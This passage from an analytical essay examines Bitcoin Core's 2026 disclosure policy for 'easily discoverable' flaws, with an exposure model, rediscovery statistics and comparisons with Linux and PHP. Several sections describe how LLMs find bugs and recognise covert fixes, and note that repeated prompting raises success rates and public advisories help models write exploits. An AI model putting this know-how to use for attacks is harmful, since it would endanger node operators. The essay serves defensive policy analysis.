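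The label "easily discoverable" also does not fully match the argument for it. Poinsot's point about covert fixes applies to flaws that are hard to find in the old code but easy to recognise from the fix. CVE-2024-52911 may be an example, since it went unnoticed for more than seven years although its eventual root-cause fix was tiny. If the label refers only to the code before the fix, such flaws stay under embargo, even though part of the developers' reasoning applies to them. If it also counts flaws that are easy to find by comparing the code with the fix, it could cover a large share of future flaws.

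Some vagueness is sensible, because a rule that named a model and a prompt would be out of date within months, and attackers could use it to work out which kinds of flaws the project would keep secret. The team could still add a sentence or two to each advisory explaining why it did or did not use the label. After a dozen cases, outsiders would have a fairly good idea of when the team uses it.

### Fixes for every maintained version

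The old disclosure policy did not mention backports. Coinlabs' *Bitcoin Core cambia la divulgazione dei bug per l’IA* (2026), an Italian account of the change, explained that long embargoes generally kept the developers from backporting fixes to older versions, so users had to wait for the next major release. There were exceptions, but operators running an older maintained version could not count on a backport.

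The developers must now fix labelled flaws in every maintained line, normally three, but the rule sets no deadline beyond "as soon as possible". The advisory comes with the fix, so a labelled flaw stays secret until the fix is ready. That could take a long time if a flaw is easy to find but hard to fix. The rule doesn't require the developers to publish an unfixed flaw after a set period, such as three months, so delays like those over the disk-filling attacks reported in 2022 remain possible.

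It is also unclear on what date a version must be maintained to qualify. A release line may be supported when someone reports a flaw but reach its end of life before the fixes are ready. Operators on that line would then read about the flaw and have to move to a newer major version to fix it.

Quick fixes also get less testing because, as Poinsot acknowledged, they will spend less time in the development code before they reach users. Wuille's covert fix for CVE-2024-52911 was there for more than four months before 29.0 came out, while other developers ran and tested the changed program. A labelled fix may have only weeks, and the backports may have less. NewsBTC described this as weighing the risk of leaving a flaw exposed against the risk of a faulty repair. The balance will depend on the code involved, since a bad limit on messages from a peer might cause some lost transactions, but a bad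 repair to the rules for valid blocks could split the network.

### An advisory alongside them

The release notes for 32.1 came out five days after the policy change. According to 채, who cites the news site CryptoSlate, they contained a promise to disclose the easily discoverable flaws fixed in that release once patches were ready for every maintained major version. The advisory therefore comes with the last of the fixes, and the first may already have been public for some time. Reports of the change often describe the fixes and the advisory as appearing together instead, and AiSeek wrote that all the maintained lines would receive the repair at the same time.

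This order protects operators on the older lines, who would otherwise read about a flaw before they had a fix to install. It also means that a labelled flaw can still have a short embargo, during which the repaired code is public but its purpose is undisclosed. If LLMs are as good at recognising covert fixes as Poinsot believes, those weeks are dangerous, and the developers have a strong reason to prepare the backports before they merge the first fix.

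Operators lose the two weeks' notice they get for other flaws. They learn that a labelled flaw exists at the same moment attackers learn how it works. But a point release is much easier to install than a new major version, because it contains few changes that could break other software. NewsBTC advised businesses to prepare by keeping a list of the versions they run, finding out which services depend on each node and having an upgrade procedure ready. That is good advice, but many operators took more than a year to act on far longer warnings.

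### What stayed the same

For any flaw without the label, the 2024 timetable is still in force, as both Coinlabs and Radar Digital made clear.

| | Before 22 October 2026, and still for flaws without the label | Since 22 October 2026, for flaws with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Severity classes | Low, medium, high, critical | The same four |
| Versions that get the fix | The next major release; backports at the developers' discretion | Every maintained version |
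| Deadline for the fix | None | "As soon as possible", with no fixed date |
| Details of low-severity flaws | Two weeks after the major release with the fix | With the fixes |
| Details of medium- and high-severity flaws | Two weeks after the last affected line's end of life | With the fixes |
| Critical flaws | Case by case | Case by case |
| Advance notice | Number and severity of the flaws, two weeks before the details | None promised |

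The developers have moved away from long embargoes only for flaws that are easy to find, and they still keep some serious flaws secret. Some of the coverage gave a broader impression. AiSeek's introduction, for instance, described the developers as "moving away from prolonged embargoes". On 10 November, nineteen days after the change, the project published three flaws, one of high severity, that it had kept secret under the old timetable. The developers had fixed all three in 2025, according to Coinlabs' *Bitcoin Core divulga tre vulnerabilità già corrette* (2026). Version 30.0 had contained the fixes for thirteen months by then.

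### One flaw under both sets of rules

The table below uses an invented flaw to show how much the label changes. The flaw lets a peer delay the arrival of new blocks at a node by several minutes. It affects every version up to 29.0, and the security team rates it medium. The release and end-of-life dates for the numbered lines and the two-week interval before disclosure are real. The dates of the report, the merge and the point releases are made up, and the new rule is applied as if it had existed in 2025.

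| Date | Under the 2024 rules | Under the new rule, with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | A researcher reports the flaw | A researcher reports the flaw, and the team labels it easily discoverable |
| 1 July 2025 | The developers merge a covert fix into the newest code | The developers merge the fix and its backports to 27.x, 28.x and 29.x |
| 1 August 2025 | No release | Point releases for all three lines, with an advisory |
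| 10 October 2025 | 30.0 comes out with the fix but does not mention the flaw | 30.0 comes out with the fix |
| 27 October 2026 | 29.x reaches its end of life, and the project gives two weeks' notice | The flaw has been public for almost fifteen months |
| 10 November 2026 | The project publishes the advisory | No further step |

The flaw stays secret for more than seventeen months under the 2024 rules and for two months under the new policy. Under the 2024 rules, a payment company running 29.x has no safe version to install until October 2025. It then has to move to a new major version without being told why the upgrade is urgent, because 29.x stays vulnerable until support ends unless the developers covertly backport the fix. With the label, the company can install a small update in August 2025 and read exactly what it fixes.

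Attackers also get the details fifteen months earlier, when almost every node on the network is vulnerable. The long embargo would have given operators time to upgrade, but the Karlsruhe count of October 2026 suggests that a large part of the network would not have done so. Nodes on release lines that were already unsupported in June 2025, such as 26.x, get no fix under either policy, so early publication only adds to their risk.

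### Riard's objection

The main recorded disagreement came from Antoine Riard, who had welcomed the first policy in 2024. According to AiSeek, Riard wanted the maintainers to remain free to release an update without an advisory and to decide in each case whether to withhold the technical details. Poinsot replied that a warning with no substance could cause panic, and people whose nodes had never been at risk might rush to upgrade.

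Riard's proposal has a recent precedent. In August 2026 Core Lightning's developers told everyone to upgrade and withheld the details for two weeks, which seems to have served their users well. But the flaw affected every earlier release, so few users could have upgraded needlessly. Flaws in Bitcoin Core often affect only some versions or settings. For example, a flaw that requires UPnP is harmless to an operator who has never turned UPnP on, but the operator needs an advisory to know that. Some operators also did not take the partial disclosure of 2018 seriously, which is another argument against vague warnings.

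Riard may have had in mind a release with no warning, rather than an alarm like Core Lightning's. That would avoid panic but hide very little, because a point release contains few changes and an attacker could examine each one. Three such releases on the same day with no explanation would themselves attract attention, and most operators would have no particular reason to install them.

An advisory could list the affected versions and settings and describe the possible damage without giving the exact messages an attacker would have to send. This compromise would answer Poinsot's worry about needless upgrades and some of Riard's worry about helping attackers. AiSeek mentions "partial details" in its account of the outcome, but elsewhere it says the advisories explain the flaw to operators.

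## Does secrecy still protect a bug that AI can find?

Secrecy protects Bitcoin Core's users from a flaw only until an attacker finds it independently. In 2017, two groups of researchers estimated that other people rediscovered between 6% and 20% of flaws within a year, and at those rates a long embargo probably did more good than harm. LLMs have since made some flaws much easier to find. In the simple model below, users are better off with a quick fix and full details if an attacker would otherwise take less than about seven months, on average, to find the flaw. Secrecy is still better for harder flaws, unless attackers can recognise the fix.

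### Poinsot's argument

An embargo helps users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Hiding a fix has also generally meant leaving older release lines without it. In exchange, users get a year or more of protection if the flaw is hard to find, but very little if anyone with an LLM can find it. In that case, the embargo mostly delays the fix. According to AiSeek, Bitcoin Core gives much the same reason for its new policy.

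Several covert fixes did reach older versions, which weakens the point about backports. Some were disclosed in 2025 and 2026, and Poinsot mentioned in 2024 that the developers had fixed CVE-2024-52922, the withheld-block flaw, in 25.1 as well as 26.0. Secrecy makes backports awkward, and sometimes too revealing to attempt, but the developers could have made more of them without giving up embargoes.

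Another weakness in the argument is that a bug can be easy to find without attackers knowing about it. Someone who wants to attack Bitcoin nodes still has to scan the right code and pick the real flaw out of the false findings. A year-long embargo is nearly useless if that usually takes three weeks, but worthwhile if it takes three years, even for a flaw that a model could find in an afternoon.

### A simple model of exposure

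The following model is only an illustration, and its rates are assumptions. Suppose attackers find a flaw at a rate of r per year, starting on the day the developers learn of it. The chance that at least one attacker knows the flaw after t years is then 1 − e^(−rt), and it becomes 1 once the developers publish the details.

Every node is vulnerable until the fix comes out. After that, the share of nodes still unpatched falls as e^(−s), where s is the number of years since the release, so 37% are unpatched after one year and 14% after two. Exposure is the chance that an attacker knows the flaw multiplied by the unpatched share, added up over time:

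Exposure = ∫ (chance that an attacker knows) × (unpatched share) dt

The result is in node-years per node. An exposure of 1.00 means that the average node spends a year unpatched while an attacker knows about the flaw.

On the slow timetable, the fix comes out after 6 months and the details after 18. This is close to what happened with CVE-2024-52911, which the developers fixed after 5.5 months and Goegge disclosed after 18. On the fast timetable, the fix and the details come out together after 1 month.

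| Timetable and rate of discovery | Before the fix | After the fix, details still secret | After publication | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, r = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Fast, r = 0.1 | 0.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slow, r = 12 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| Fast, r = 12 | 0.03 | – | 1.00 | 1.03 |

At r = 0.1, an attacker needs ten years on average to find the flaw. The slow timetable is much better in this case, because more than 60% of nodes have upgraded before anyone outside the project is likely to know about the flaw. At r = 12, the average falls to one month. Nodes on the slow timetable are then in danger without a fix for most of the first six months, and for the next year their operators have a fix but no warning. The fast timetable is better by 0.39 node-years.

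The two timetables give equal exposure at a rate of about 1.65, or an average of seven months before an attacker finds the flaw. One month is a demanding target for the developers, though. They took 135 days from Project Loupe's report of the node stall to finish the backports, mostly before the new policy existed. If the fast timetable took that long, its exposure at r = 12 would be 1.29, still lower than the slow timetable's, but only by 0.13.

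### Operators who upgrade slowly

On the fast timetable, almost all the danger comes after publication and falls on operators who have not upgraded yet. This is a serious drawback, and the model's assumed upgrade speed seems about right for the first year. In the model, 34% of nodes are still vulnerable thirteen months after a fix. When the project disclosed CVE-2024-52911 thirteen months after its fix, monitoring sites put the real share at just over 32% or about 43%.

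After that, real operators upgrade more slowly than those in the model. In the model, 22% of nodes are still unpatched after eighteen months, but in October 2026, eighteen months after the release of 29.0, 43.6% of public Bitcoin Core nodes in the Karlsruhe count were running unsupported versions. Some of their operators may never upgrade.

Secrecy can help even operators who never upgrade, because it delays an attacker's discovery of the flaw. The slow timetable gives them about sixteen more months of safety than the fast one at r = 0.1, but eleven more days at r = 12. Developers can therefore do little for these operators if a flaw is easy to find, and keeping it secret for their sake leaves everyone else without a warning.

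Operators can sometimes protect themselves without upgrading, but only if they know what is wrong. In early November 2026, the developers of LND, a Lightning program, published a defence against a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that many nodes run on. Operators could block the demonstrated attack by restarting their existing version with one setting changed, although they still needed to fix the kernel (Bitcoin Optech, 2026). An exchange could also stop its Bitcoin node from accepting connections from strangers for a few days while it tests an update.

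Publishing the details may also persuade operators to upgrade faster. Suppose it doubles the speed at which the remaining operators upgrade, on either timetable. The fast timetable is then better whenever an attacker would find the flaw within 21 months on average (a rate above about 0.57 a year). This assumption makes the case for speed much stronger, so it matters a lot how operators really respond.

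The evidence on whether warnings prompt operators to upgrade is mixed. In 2018, one mining pool upgraded within eighteen minutes of a private warning, and developers believed that most of the network's computing power had followed within three days. The public disclosure of CVE-2024-52911 seems to have prompted few operators to upgrade. But it came more than a year after the fix, when most attentive operators had already upgraded, so it is a poor guide to how people would respond to an advisory about a new release.

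### One attacker or everyone

The model is biased in favour of publication because it assumes that a flaw known to one attacker is as dangerous as a published one. A lone attacker might save the flaw for later or never use it, but after publication anyone can try to exploit it.

At r = 12, the fast timetable loses its advantage if a year of exposure to the public is more than about 1.6 times as dangerous as a year of exposure to private finders. The ratio could easily be much higher for a hard flaw with a single private finder.

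Keeping a flaw secret differs less from publishing it when the flaw is easy to find. If attackers find a flaw at a rate of twelve a year, about a dozen will know of it after one year, and some will probably share or sell it. By then the flaw is only nominally secret. Publishing it would still inform far more people, so it is reasonable to want more confidence that a flaw is easy to find before publishing it than the break-even rate alone would require.

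Exposure time is also a poor measure of harm for some attacks. A flaw that stalls nodes does damage for as long as the attacker keeps using it, so node-years matter. Thieves may need only one opportunity. AiSeek reports that attackers who exploited the Coldcard hardware wallet took 594 bitcoins in 25 minutes. For a flaw like that, users need a fix before the first attack, and a month of exposure can be as bad as a year. This is another reason to leave critical flaws out of any fixed timetable.

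### Rediscovery before language models

Researchers measured rediscovery well before LLMs could find serious bugs. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android. They estimated that 15% to 20% of these vulnerabilities had at least two independent discoverers within a year. In the model, this is a rate of 0.16 to 0.22 per year.

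In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied more than 200 exploits (working attacks) for flaws that the software's makers did not know about. They estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. On average, an exploit and its flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

The two estimates probably differ partly because they are based on different kinds of bugs. The flaws in the RAND study came from a private collection of exploits, whose owners had reason to prefer flaws that others were unlikely to find. Herr and colleagues used bugs that people had reported to the makers of heavily studied programs.

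Both estimates support the old kind of embargo. At a rate of 0.2, the top of the range, exposure is about 0.50 on the slow timetable and 1.00 on the fast one. The two exposures would be equal only if discovery were eight times as fast.

Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet about it, so more people may have known about each flaw than the studies counted. But many of the people who rediscovered flaws were honest researchers, whose discoveries put nobody in danger. These errors work in opposite directions, and it is hard to tell which is larger.

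Bitcoin Core's record looks similar. At least three of the 25 entries on its list of advisories as of September 2026 describe flaws that someone independently rediscovered before the project published them: the double-spending bug of 2018, the attack using block headers that take little computation to produce, and the attack that fills disks with invalid blocks. This count covers many years, so it isn't an annual rate, and it excludes anyone who found a flaw but never told the project.

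### Rediscovery with language models

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes an experiment that the security researcher Sean Heelan ran in 2025. Heelan had already found a use-after-free bug, the same type as CVE-2024-52911, by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan then gave several models the relevant code, about 3,300 lines, and asked each model 100 times to look for that type of bug.

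OpenAI's o3 found the flaw in 8 of the 100 runs and reported bugs that did not exist in 28 others. When Heelan gave it about 12,000 lines of code, it found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but it also found a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about.

An attacker could make up for these low success rates by repeating the prompt. At 8% per run, 30 runs would have a 92% chance of finding the flaw, and even at 1%, 300 runs would have a 95% chance.

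If all attackers together scan the faulty code N times a year, and each scan finds the flaw with probability q, then r is roughly N × q. It reaches the break-even rate of 1.65 at about 21 scans a year if q is 8%, or about 165 if q is 1%. A scan of all of Bitcoin Core can take hundreds of sessions, so 165 full scans would be expensive, but a few well-funded attackers could afford them together.

Heelan's experiment made the bug easier to find than it would be for a real attacker. The shorter test used code that Heelan had chosen because it contained the flaw, and the prompt named the type of bug. An attacker without that help would have to scan much more code and sort through far more false reports. But o3 is more than a year and a half old, and newer models are much better at this work.

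By 2026, maintainers were receiving multiple reports of the same bugs. The Linux kernel project complained of "enormous duplication", with different people finding the same bugs by using the same tools. Bitcoin Core received two independent reports of one of the flaws that it disclosed that autumn. If two honest researchers can find the same flaw within weeks of each other, an attacker might also be able to find it. These cases don't establish an annual rate, since nobody knows how many people were looking or how many would have attacked, but they make an annual rate of 12 believable for the easiest flaws.

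Many such flaws also seem to remain. In early November, BTCPay Server's developers released fixes for 85 security findings from a single AI scanning programme run by Anthropic, according to Bitcoin Optech.

### Judging which flaws are easy

The developers have to guess r when they decide whether to label a flaw, and they will sometimes guess wrong. By the model's rough estimate, exposure rises by 0.56 node-years if they treat a hard flaw (r = 0.1) as easy, and by 0.39 if they treat an easy one (r = 12) as hard.

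On these numbers, the developers should use the label only if they are at least about 60% sure that a flaw is easy to find. If publication doubles the speed of upgrades, the threshold falls to about 26%, so the developers need to estimate how their users respond to warnings. The threshold would be higher than either figure if public attackers are much more dangerous than private ones.

Bitcoin Core's developers have misjudged flaws before, including the one that Poinsot held back in October 2025 after they raised its severity. They could correct that mistake because they had not yet published the details. They can also end a mistaken embargo early, but they can't make a published flaw secret again. In doubtful cases, this is a reason to prepare the backports first and decide about the advisory shortly before release.

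Willy Tarreau, who created the network program HAProxy and has long worked on the Linux kernel, thinks the strength of the model hardly matters. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Tarreau (2026) argues that a determined researcher could run a small model several times and help it look deeper. Larger models find bugs faster, which matters to defenders because they have to find them first, but an attacker can wait.

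This is right about attackers who have already chosen a target. Heelan's repeated runs show how persistence can make up for a low success rate, but only if that rate is above zero. Heelan also tried two older Anthropic models on the same task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not find the flaw in 100 runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, found it in three. OpenAI's o3, released two months later, found it in eight.

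A flaw that is hard to find today may therefore be easy to find in six months, while the old timetable still keeps it secret for another year. Suppose r is 0.1 until a better model comes out after six months and raises it to 12. Exposure on the slow timetable is then 0.94, compared with 0.44 if models had stayed the same. Secrecy loses nearly all of its benefit, even though the developers judged the flaw correctly when they received the report.

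Re-examining secret flaws with each new AI model would help most before a fix is released, because the developers could speed up the release. If every maintained version already has the fix, early publication has no benefit in the theoretical model unless it makes people upgrade faster. If older maintained versions still lack the fix, the developers could backport it, giving operators on those versions a fix to install, and publish the details.

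### When the fix reveals the flaw

Poinsot is also worried that LLMs can recognise covert fixes. A person who wants to find them has to read hundreds of dull changes with misleading titles. An LLM can read every change as it appears and check whether an attacker could have exploited the old code. The attacker then has a few dozen changed lines to study instead of the whole program.

There is some direct evidence that AI helps with patch diffing. In April 2025 the security researcher Matthew Keely used LLMs to compare the code before and after a fix to Erlang's SSH software, which lets people log in to computers remotely. In *How I Used AI to Create a Working Exploit for CVE-2025-32433 Before Public PoCs Existed*, Keely wrote that the models explained the flaw and helped to write a working attack before anyone had published one. However, Keely already knew that the change fixed a critical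 flaw, while an attacker looking for covert fixes in Bitcoin Core first has to work out which changes fix flaws.

The table below adds patch diffing to the model. "Hard" means r = 0.1, and an attacker who can recognise a fix does so at a rate of 12 a year, which takes a month on average. The middle column shows another timetable the developers could have chosen, in which they release the fix after one month and publish the details a year later.

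| Type of flaw | Fix at 6 months, details at 18 | Fix at 1 month, details at 13 | Fix and details at 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to find, and nobody recognises the fix | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Hard to find, but attackers recognise the fix once it is released | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| The same, but on the slow timetable the fix is in the public code for five months before release | 1.33 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
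| Easy to find | 1.42 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The third row is the most worrying for Bitcoin Core. Wuille's covert fix for CVE-2024-52911 was public for five months before 29.0 came out. If attackers can recognise such a fix within a month, they have several months in which every node is vulnerable and no release contains the fix. The slow timetable then does almost as badly for a flaw that nobody could have found in the old code as for one that was easy to find.

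Nobody is known to have recognised the fix for CVE-2024-52911 in eighteen months, which is evidence against such a high rate. But attackers may not have been looking, and models improved a great deal in that time. The new policy calls for speed only with labelled flaws, but the sensible precaution would be to release every security fix as soon as possible after merging it.

### A quick fix without the details

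In every row of the table, releasing the fix early and keeping the details secret does at least as well as the other two timetables. Antoine Riard wanted the developers to be free to do something close to this. Tarreau already does it by removing unneeded details from the descriptions of changes, then merging the fixes and releasing them without an embargo.

The model leaves out the best argument for publishing, which is that a warning gives operators a reason to install the fix. For a flaw that is easy to find, publishing is better than a quiet release if it makes operators upgrade about 5% faster. If the flaw is hard to find but the fix is easy to recognise, they would have to upgrade about 14% faster. A clear advisory could plausibly achieve either of these small increases. If the flaw is hard to find and nobody would recognise the fix, operators would have to upgrade more than twenty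 times faster, which is unrealistic.

So Poinsot's policy makes sense for flaws that are easy to find, even if publishing the advisory leads only a few more people to upgrade. The same reasoning supports early publication when a flaw is hard to find but its fix reveals it, a case the label may not cover. It doesn't support giving up secrecy altogether.

The details do help attackers, however. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang et al., 2024) tested whether GPT-4, then one of the best models, could exploit 15 known flaws. GPT-4 exploited 87% of them with the public description of the flaw and 7% without it. Current models need less help, so the difference has probably shrunk, but a good description still saves an attacker time.

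An advisory can warn people without including everything an attacker would want. The most dangerous part is often the test that reproduces the flaw, because it may be most of a working attack. In November 2026, Core Lightning's developers published the source code of several security fixes but temporarily held back the tests, according to Bitcoin Optech. Bitcoin Core could do the same with little downside. An attacker with an LLM might write the missing test within hours, but even a few hours would help operators who install updates the same day.

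### Linux: an AI-found bug is not a secret

The Linux kernel project went further than Bitcoin Core in 2026. It declared that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" and that handling them on a private mailing list wastes everyone's time. It asked people who find bugs with AI tools to assume that somebody else has found them too, and to read its documentation and write a patch instead of sending a report they don't understand.

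The project's reasoning was partly the same as Poinsot's, but it was also worried about its maintainers. AI reports had made the private list almost unmanageable. Maintainers spent their time forwarding messages or telling people that someone had fixed the bug weeks earlier. Secrecy led to more duplicate reports because people who reported bugs privately could not see each other's reports. Bitcoin Core's private address has the same problem, which the new policy does not solve because a labelled flaw stays private until the fixes are ready.

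The Linux rule depends on how someone found the bug, which is simple to apply if people are honest about their tools. Bitcoin Core's label instead depends on how easily someone else could find the bug. This is harder to judge but fits the argument better, because a flaw found with AI is not necessarily easy to find.

Other maintainers had reached similar conclusions that spring. In the discussion that Tarreau joined, Jeremy Stanley was tempted to treat every flaw found with an LLM as trivially discoverable and stop using embargoes for them. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, arguing that an LLM will give a similar answer to anyone who asks a similar question. His argument overstates how consistent models are, since o3 missed Heelan's flaw in 92 of 100 runs. But if enough people ask, it is very likely that at least one other person will find the same flaw.

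Tarreau wrote that "embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed for as long as the developers do nothing. This describes the months before a fix well, but it applies less well afterwards, when the danger depends on how many people have installed the fix. Tarreau did not want projects to give up stable versions and send everyone to the newest code, since stable versions are a comfort to users and let developers take risks elsewhere. Bitcoin Core's promise to backport labelled fixes also depends on keeping stable versions.

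### PHP: a leak and a race

The day before Bitcoin Core changed its policy, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

The developers had tried to keep the flaws secret until the fixes were ready, but word leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) described widespread fear that attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, as SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), but nobody had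 reported mass exploitation.

The leak supports the case against long embargoes, because even a short one failed. But the attacks show how little time operators have after publication. In the model, fewer than 2% of Bitcoin nodes would have installed a fix within five days. Exchanges and miners would probably be quicker, but most of the network would still be vulnerable when the first attacks began.

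Some websites bought time by restricting access while they installed the fixes. A business that runs a Bitcoin node could do the same by connecting it only to peers it trusts, if someone there reads the advisory the day it comes out. The advisory would not help a hobbyist who checks for updates twice a year, but a longer embargo would not have protected that node for long either if the flaw really was easy to find.

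## 28 October to 20 November 2026: the first disclosures under the new policy

In the month after the policy change, Bitcoin Core's developers disclosed seven flaws. They disclosed four under the new rule, three on 28 October and one on 20 November. Project Loupe, Spiral's LLM-based scanner, was the first to report each of these four. The developers disclosed the other three on 10 November under the 2024 timetable, thirteen months after releasing the fixes.

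| Published | Flaw | Severity | What could happen | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October | CVE-2026-117349 | Medium | An attacker could exhaust a node's memory | 29.5, 30.4, 31.2, 32.1 |
| 28 October | CVE-2026-117350 | Medium | An attacker could exhaust a node's memory, except on Linux | 29.5, 30.4, 31.2, 32.1 |
| 28 October | Overflow in undo data | Low | A node could crash | 29.5, 30.4, 31.2, 32.1 |
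| 10 November | CVE-2025-62861 | High | A miner's node could stop building blocks | 28.3, 29.2, 30.0 |
| 10 November | Tor permissions | Probably medium | A node could give special permissions to strangers | 28.3, 29.2, 30.0 |
| 10 November | Block processing | Probably medium | An attacker could interfere with how a node handles blocks | 28.3, 29.2, 30.0 |
| 20 November | CVE-2026-117348 | Medium | One message could stall a node for over a dozen seconds | 30.5, 31.3, 32.1 |

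### 28 October: two memory exhaustions and an overflow

Two of the October flaws let an attacker keep sending data to a node until it ran out of memory and stopped. A node has to hold some of the data its peers send, at least until it has checked the data, and in these cases nothing effectively limited the amount. Daodu reported that CVE-2026-117350 affected only nodes on operating systems other than Linux, which would include Windows and macOS.

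The medium ratings are a little surprising, because Bitcoin Core lists an earlier memory exhaustion flaw, CVE-2019-25220, as an example of high severity. The project reserves "medium" for flaws of limited scope or exploitability. CVE-2026-117350 may qualify because it affects only certain operating systems, and something else presumably limited CVE-2026-117349.

The low-severity flaw was an overflow in undo data, where a node records the outputs each block spent in case it has to reverse the block. An overflow happens when a number becomes too large for the space set aside for it, and the program carries on with a wrong value.

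Such an error can crash a node yet pose little practical risk. CVE-2025-46597, the rare crash on 32-bit computers that the project disclosed in 2025, was also an overflow, in a block size check. An attacker needed a block larger than 1 GB to trigger it, and according to Bitcoin Core, no peer could send one in an ordinary block message. The node could in theory have rebuilt such a block from transactions it already held, but only if its operator had raised the mempool limit above 3 GB on a machine with at most 4 GB of memory.

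Daodu knew of no attacks that had used any of the October flaws against live nodes. People who kept their coins on an exchange or in a hardware wallet did not need to do anything, because crashing a node does not give anyone access to private keys.

Operators could install all three fixes without changing to a new major version. This was true even for those on 29.x, which had reached its end of life on 27 October, the day before the disclosure, because 29.5 contained the fixes.

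### Which flaws were the first under the new rule

채 described the flaw of 20 November as the first application of the new policy, but the October flaws fit that description better. Under the 2024 timetable, the project would have published the undo-data flaw on 10 November, two weeks after the release of 32.1. The two medium-severity flaws would have stayed secret until two weeks after 31.x reached its end of life, because 31.0 and 31.1 lacked the fixes.

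Support for 31.x ends when 34.x comes out. The last three major releases came 187 days apart on average, and at that pace 34.x will come out in early November 2027. Under the old rules, the project would then have disclosed the two flaws in the middle of that month. Instead, it disclosed them one day after releasing 32.1, with fixes for every maintained line, as the new rule requires.

The flaws disclosed on 28 October were almost certainly the first to carry the "easily discoverable" label. The developers could have disclosed them without it, under their older exception for serious issues that need no embargo, but it would be odd to use that exception six days after adopting a specific rule for the same situation. CVE-2026-117348 came next, and may have attracted more attention as a test of the policy because reports of it mentioned the label.

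The best evidence on who found the October flaws is Bitcoin Optech's podcast of 3 November, which discussed three earlier Bitcoin Core advisories for flaws that Loupe had found first. These must be the advisories of 28 October, since the project is not known to have published any others between May and the podcast. Other researchers had reported some of the same flaws, but after Loupe.

At least two of the four flaws, counting CVE-2026-117348, were each reported by more than one finder before publication. Of the flaws in the 25 older advisories, at least three are known to have been rediscovered independently. Four flaws are too few to establish a rate, and the developers chose these four because they were easy to find. Still, duplicate reports would be expected if the developers are applying the label to the right flaws.

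### 10 November: a flaw that could stop a miner

CVE-2025-62861, the most serious of the seven, could leave a miner's node unable to build blocks after a reorganisation. When a node switches to a competing branch, it returns transactions from the abandoned blocks to its mempool so that miners can include them in a later block. According to EconoTimes, the fault was in how nodes restored version 3 transactions.

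Version 3 transactions follow stricter rules known as TRUC, for "topologically restricted until confirmation". While such a transaction is waiting for a block, it may have only one waiting child, meaning a transaction that spends one of its outputs. A node can replace that child with a new one that pays enough in fees, which developers call sibling eviction.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-62861*, an automated summary from a security company, explains the flaw. A node relaxes some mempool limits while it restores transactions after a reorganisation. The developers had not applied this exception to sibling eviction, so the node could evict a parent transaction and keep the children that depended on it. The summary expands TRUC incorrectly, but its account of the flaw agrees with the one in EconoTimes.

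A miner's node regularly builds a template, a draft block of transactions from the mempool, for the mining machines to work on. When the mempool contained orphaned children, the draft included transactions that spent missing outputs, so the node could not produce a valid template. Restarting the node solved the problem temporarily. The flaw did not let anyone steal coins or create new ones.

For a large miner, the cost could still have been high. A pool with a tenth of the network's computing power finds a block about every 100 minutes. At $80,626 per bitcoin, the price Daodu gave in late October 2026, the 3.125 new bitcoins in each block were worth about $252,000. A pool would probably have noticed missing templates within minutes and switched to another node. But if its spare nodes ran the same version and went through the same reorganisation, those could have failed at the same time.

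### The two smaller flaws of 10 November

In *Bitcoin Core Tor Bug and Mining Flaw*, Jones (2026) described the other two flaws as affecting Tor permissions and block processing. An operator can whitelist trusted peers to give them special permissions. According to a social media post that Intruder collected, the whitelist setting could make a node treat peers that connected through Tor as trusted. Those peers are anonymous, so the operator could not know who they were.

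Thompson (2026), in *Bitcoin Core Warns of Tor Bug Affecting Thousands of Nodes*, wrote that thousands of nodes may have faced risks to their privacy and reliability. That number is possible, since Bitnodes counted 14,777 reachable nodes with Tor addresses in March 2026. However, the Tor flaw mattered only to operators who had used the whitelist, probably a minority.

One of these two flaws is probably the one that Poinsot held back in October 2025, after the security team raised its severity from low to medium. The developers had fixed that flaw in 30.0, so its new publication date was 10 November 2026, two weeks after the end of life of 29.x. Neither of the smaller flaws seems to have been rated low, because in October 2025 the project would have published any low-severity flaw fixed in 30.0.

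### What the old timetable did for these flaws

The embargo on the mining flaw lasted thirteen months after the fix because the 2024 timetable counts whole release lines. During that time, it protected only people who had not installed a minor update or moved to a newer release line.

In March 2026, about five months after the fixes, Bitnodes counted 2,189 nodes running version 28.1 and 1,671 running 29.0. Together they made up almost 17% of reachable nodes, and all of them had the mining flaw. Very few would have been creating blocks, so the number of miners at risk was much smaller. With an advisory in October 2025, those miners could have learned which update they needed and that a restart would help in the meantime.

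Nobody is known to have found the mining flaw independently during the embargo, but this is weak evidence that it was hard to find. Honest researchers mostly examine the newest code, as Project Loupe does, and that code had not contained the flaw since 2025. An attacker who wanted to disrupt miners would have had reason to scan the old releases miners still ran.

The developers had covertly backported these fixes to versions 28.3 and 29.2. Other cases suggest that this is possible when developers can justify a change without mentioning the vulnerability. In 2025, for example, they backported a fix for two disk-filling attacks by limiting how quickly a node writes to its log, which is a sensible feature in any program.

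The developers had an even better public reason to backport the fix for CVE-2024-52922, the withheld-block flaw. Users had complained publicly about slow block downloads on 8 May 2023. The developers merged a mitigation on 24 May and its backport the next day, and everyone could see why an older release line would need it. A covert backport is difficult mainly when the fix has no good public reason, or has one too trivial to justify changing a stable release.

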